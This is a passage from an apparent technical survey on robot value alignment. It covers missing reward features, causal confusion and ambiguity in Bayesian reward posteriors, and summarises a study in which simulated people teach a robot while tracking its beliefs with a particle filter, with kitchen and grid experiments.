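The sum covers possible situations, and the minimum is over linear transformations F. The score is high if a simple calculation can recover the person's features from the robot's and the robot has few unnecessary features. A robot that feeds every camera pixel into its reward may have all the necessary information, but the penalty λ lowers its score because it needs far more data to work out which pixels matter. Nobody can read φ_H directly, so the formula defines a goal rather than a procedure.

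The joint estimate of reward and β offers some protection against missing features. Suppose the manager gave her six mixed answers deliberately, choosing the arc whenever there was a meeting next door because the quick pass is noisier. The robot has no feature for noise, so it treats her answers as unreliable and becomes less confident. This is safer than being sure of the wrong reward, but the robot will not learn what she wants from more answers of the same kind. A low estimate of β can prompt it to ask for a new feature, which she could teach by methods such as FERRET.

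This warning fails if the missing feature always changes with one the robot already models. If every quiet route the robot showed her also kept well away from people, her answers would fit a preference for clearance perfectly. The robot would estimate a high β and become confident in the wrong explanation. Researchers call this causal confusion. Bewley and Lecue's simulated car, which learned to stay in a narrow corridor, is an example.

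When the model includes both features, a posterior can preserve the ambiguity between them. Suppose every comparison pairs a slow, wide arc with a quick, close pass, and the weights for slowness and clearance have independent normal priors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the two paths always differ as much in slowness as in clearance, the answers depend only on the sum of the weights. The difference between the weights keeps its original standard deviation of 1.41 however many answers the robot receives. The robot can resolve the ambiguity by asking the person to compare a slow, close pass with a quick, wide one. A network with a single best estimate splits the credit between the features without showing that the split is arbitrary.

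Bobu and colleagues conclude that better representations always take more human effort. People can provide more varied examples, specify and extend the features, or design extra training tasks that reveal what matters to them. The best choice depends on which kind of effort the robot's users can manage.

### Teaching a robot whose beliefs are hidden

People who know a robot is learning may choose their actions partly to teach it. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning models this as a game in which the person and the robot share a reward function that only the person knows. To teach well, the person needs some idea of what the robot already believes. Earlier versions assumed people could see the robot's beliefs directly.

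*Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Li, Shi and colleagues, AAAI 2026) removes this assumption. In its method, PFHDP, the simulated person estimates the robot's beliefs from its actions. In each round the robot acts first, and the person sees its action before choosing their own. Both then update their beliefs.

The robot updates its probability b(R) for each possible reward function by Bayes' rule:

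b′(R) ∝ P(person's action | state, robot's action, b, R) · b(R)

The likelihood follows the Boltzmann rule, with Q-values that include the benefit of teaching the robot. These Q-values should depend on what the person thinks the robot believes. The robot cannot observe this, so it uses its actual belief b, on the grounds that the two will eventually match.

The person's update uses a particle filter, which represents uncertainty about the robot's belief as 100 guesses, called particles. In each round, the person revises every particle as the robot would revise its own belief, then weights it by the probability that a robot with that belief would have acted as the real robot did. The filter then copies particles with high weights and drops those with low weights.

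For example, suppose a cook is making either soup or salad and has four guesses about the probability the robot assigns to soup: 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The robot fetches onions, which it would do only if it thought soup more likely. The cook rules out the lower two guesses, and their average estimate rises from 0.5 to 0.7. If the cook wants salad, they now have a reason to pick up lettuce, which goes only in the salad, instead of tomatoes, which go in both dishes.

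Li and colleagues tested PFHDP in a simulated kitchen like this one and in a grid where the two partners collected rewards. They compared it with three other methods, including one that assumed a perfectly rational person and one that allowed for random errors but ignored the person's estimate of the robot's beliefs. In the kitchen, PFHDP gave the person's true preference the highest probability, and it earned the most reward in the larger versions. It also did best on the grid, although the robot's estimates fluctuated more there.

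Li and colleagues then varied the person's β in the kitchen over 500 rounds. The person's estimate of the robot's belief settled close to the real belief after about 80 rounds with β = 10, 140 with β = 5 and 260 with β = 1. With β = 0.5 it never settled, and neither did the robot's belief about the person's preference. They explain that such a person acts too randomly to give the robot useful evidence. The robot's mistaken updates then make its actions a poor guide to what it believes.

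Randomness in the person's answers should only slow the robot's learning, not stop it. In the corridor example, lowering β from 1 to 0.5 reduces the average gain in log-odds from 0.46 to 0.12 per answer, which would still add up to about 60 over 500 answers. The failure may therefore come partly from the robot using its own belief in place of the person's estimate, which makes its likelihood wrong whenever the two differ.

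Agreement about the robot's beliefs also did not guarantee that those beliefs were correct. The person and the robot agreed soonest at β = 10, but the robot gave the person's true preference a lower probability than at β = 5. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because highly rational people take fewer teaching actions. This untested explanation is surprising because the Q-values that such people maximise already include the benefits of teaching.

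The people in these tests were all simulated by programs that followed the Boltzmann rule, and in PFHDP the programs also tracked the robot's beliefs with a particle filter. Real cooks may not try to teach the robot at all. If a cook who wants salad picks up tomatoes only because they are nearby, a robot that expects to be taught will assume that someone making salad would have chosen lettuce, and become more confident that the cook wants soup.
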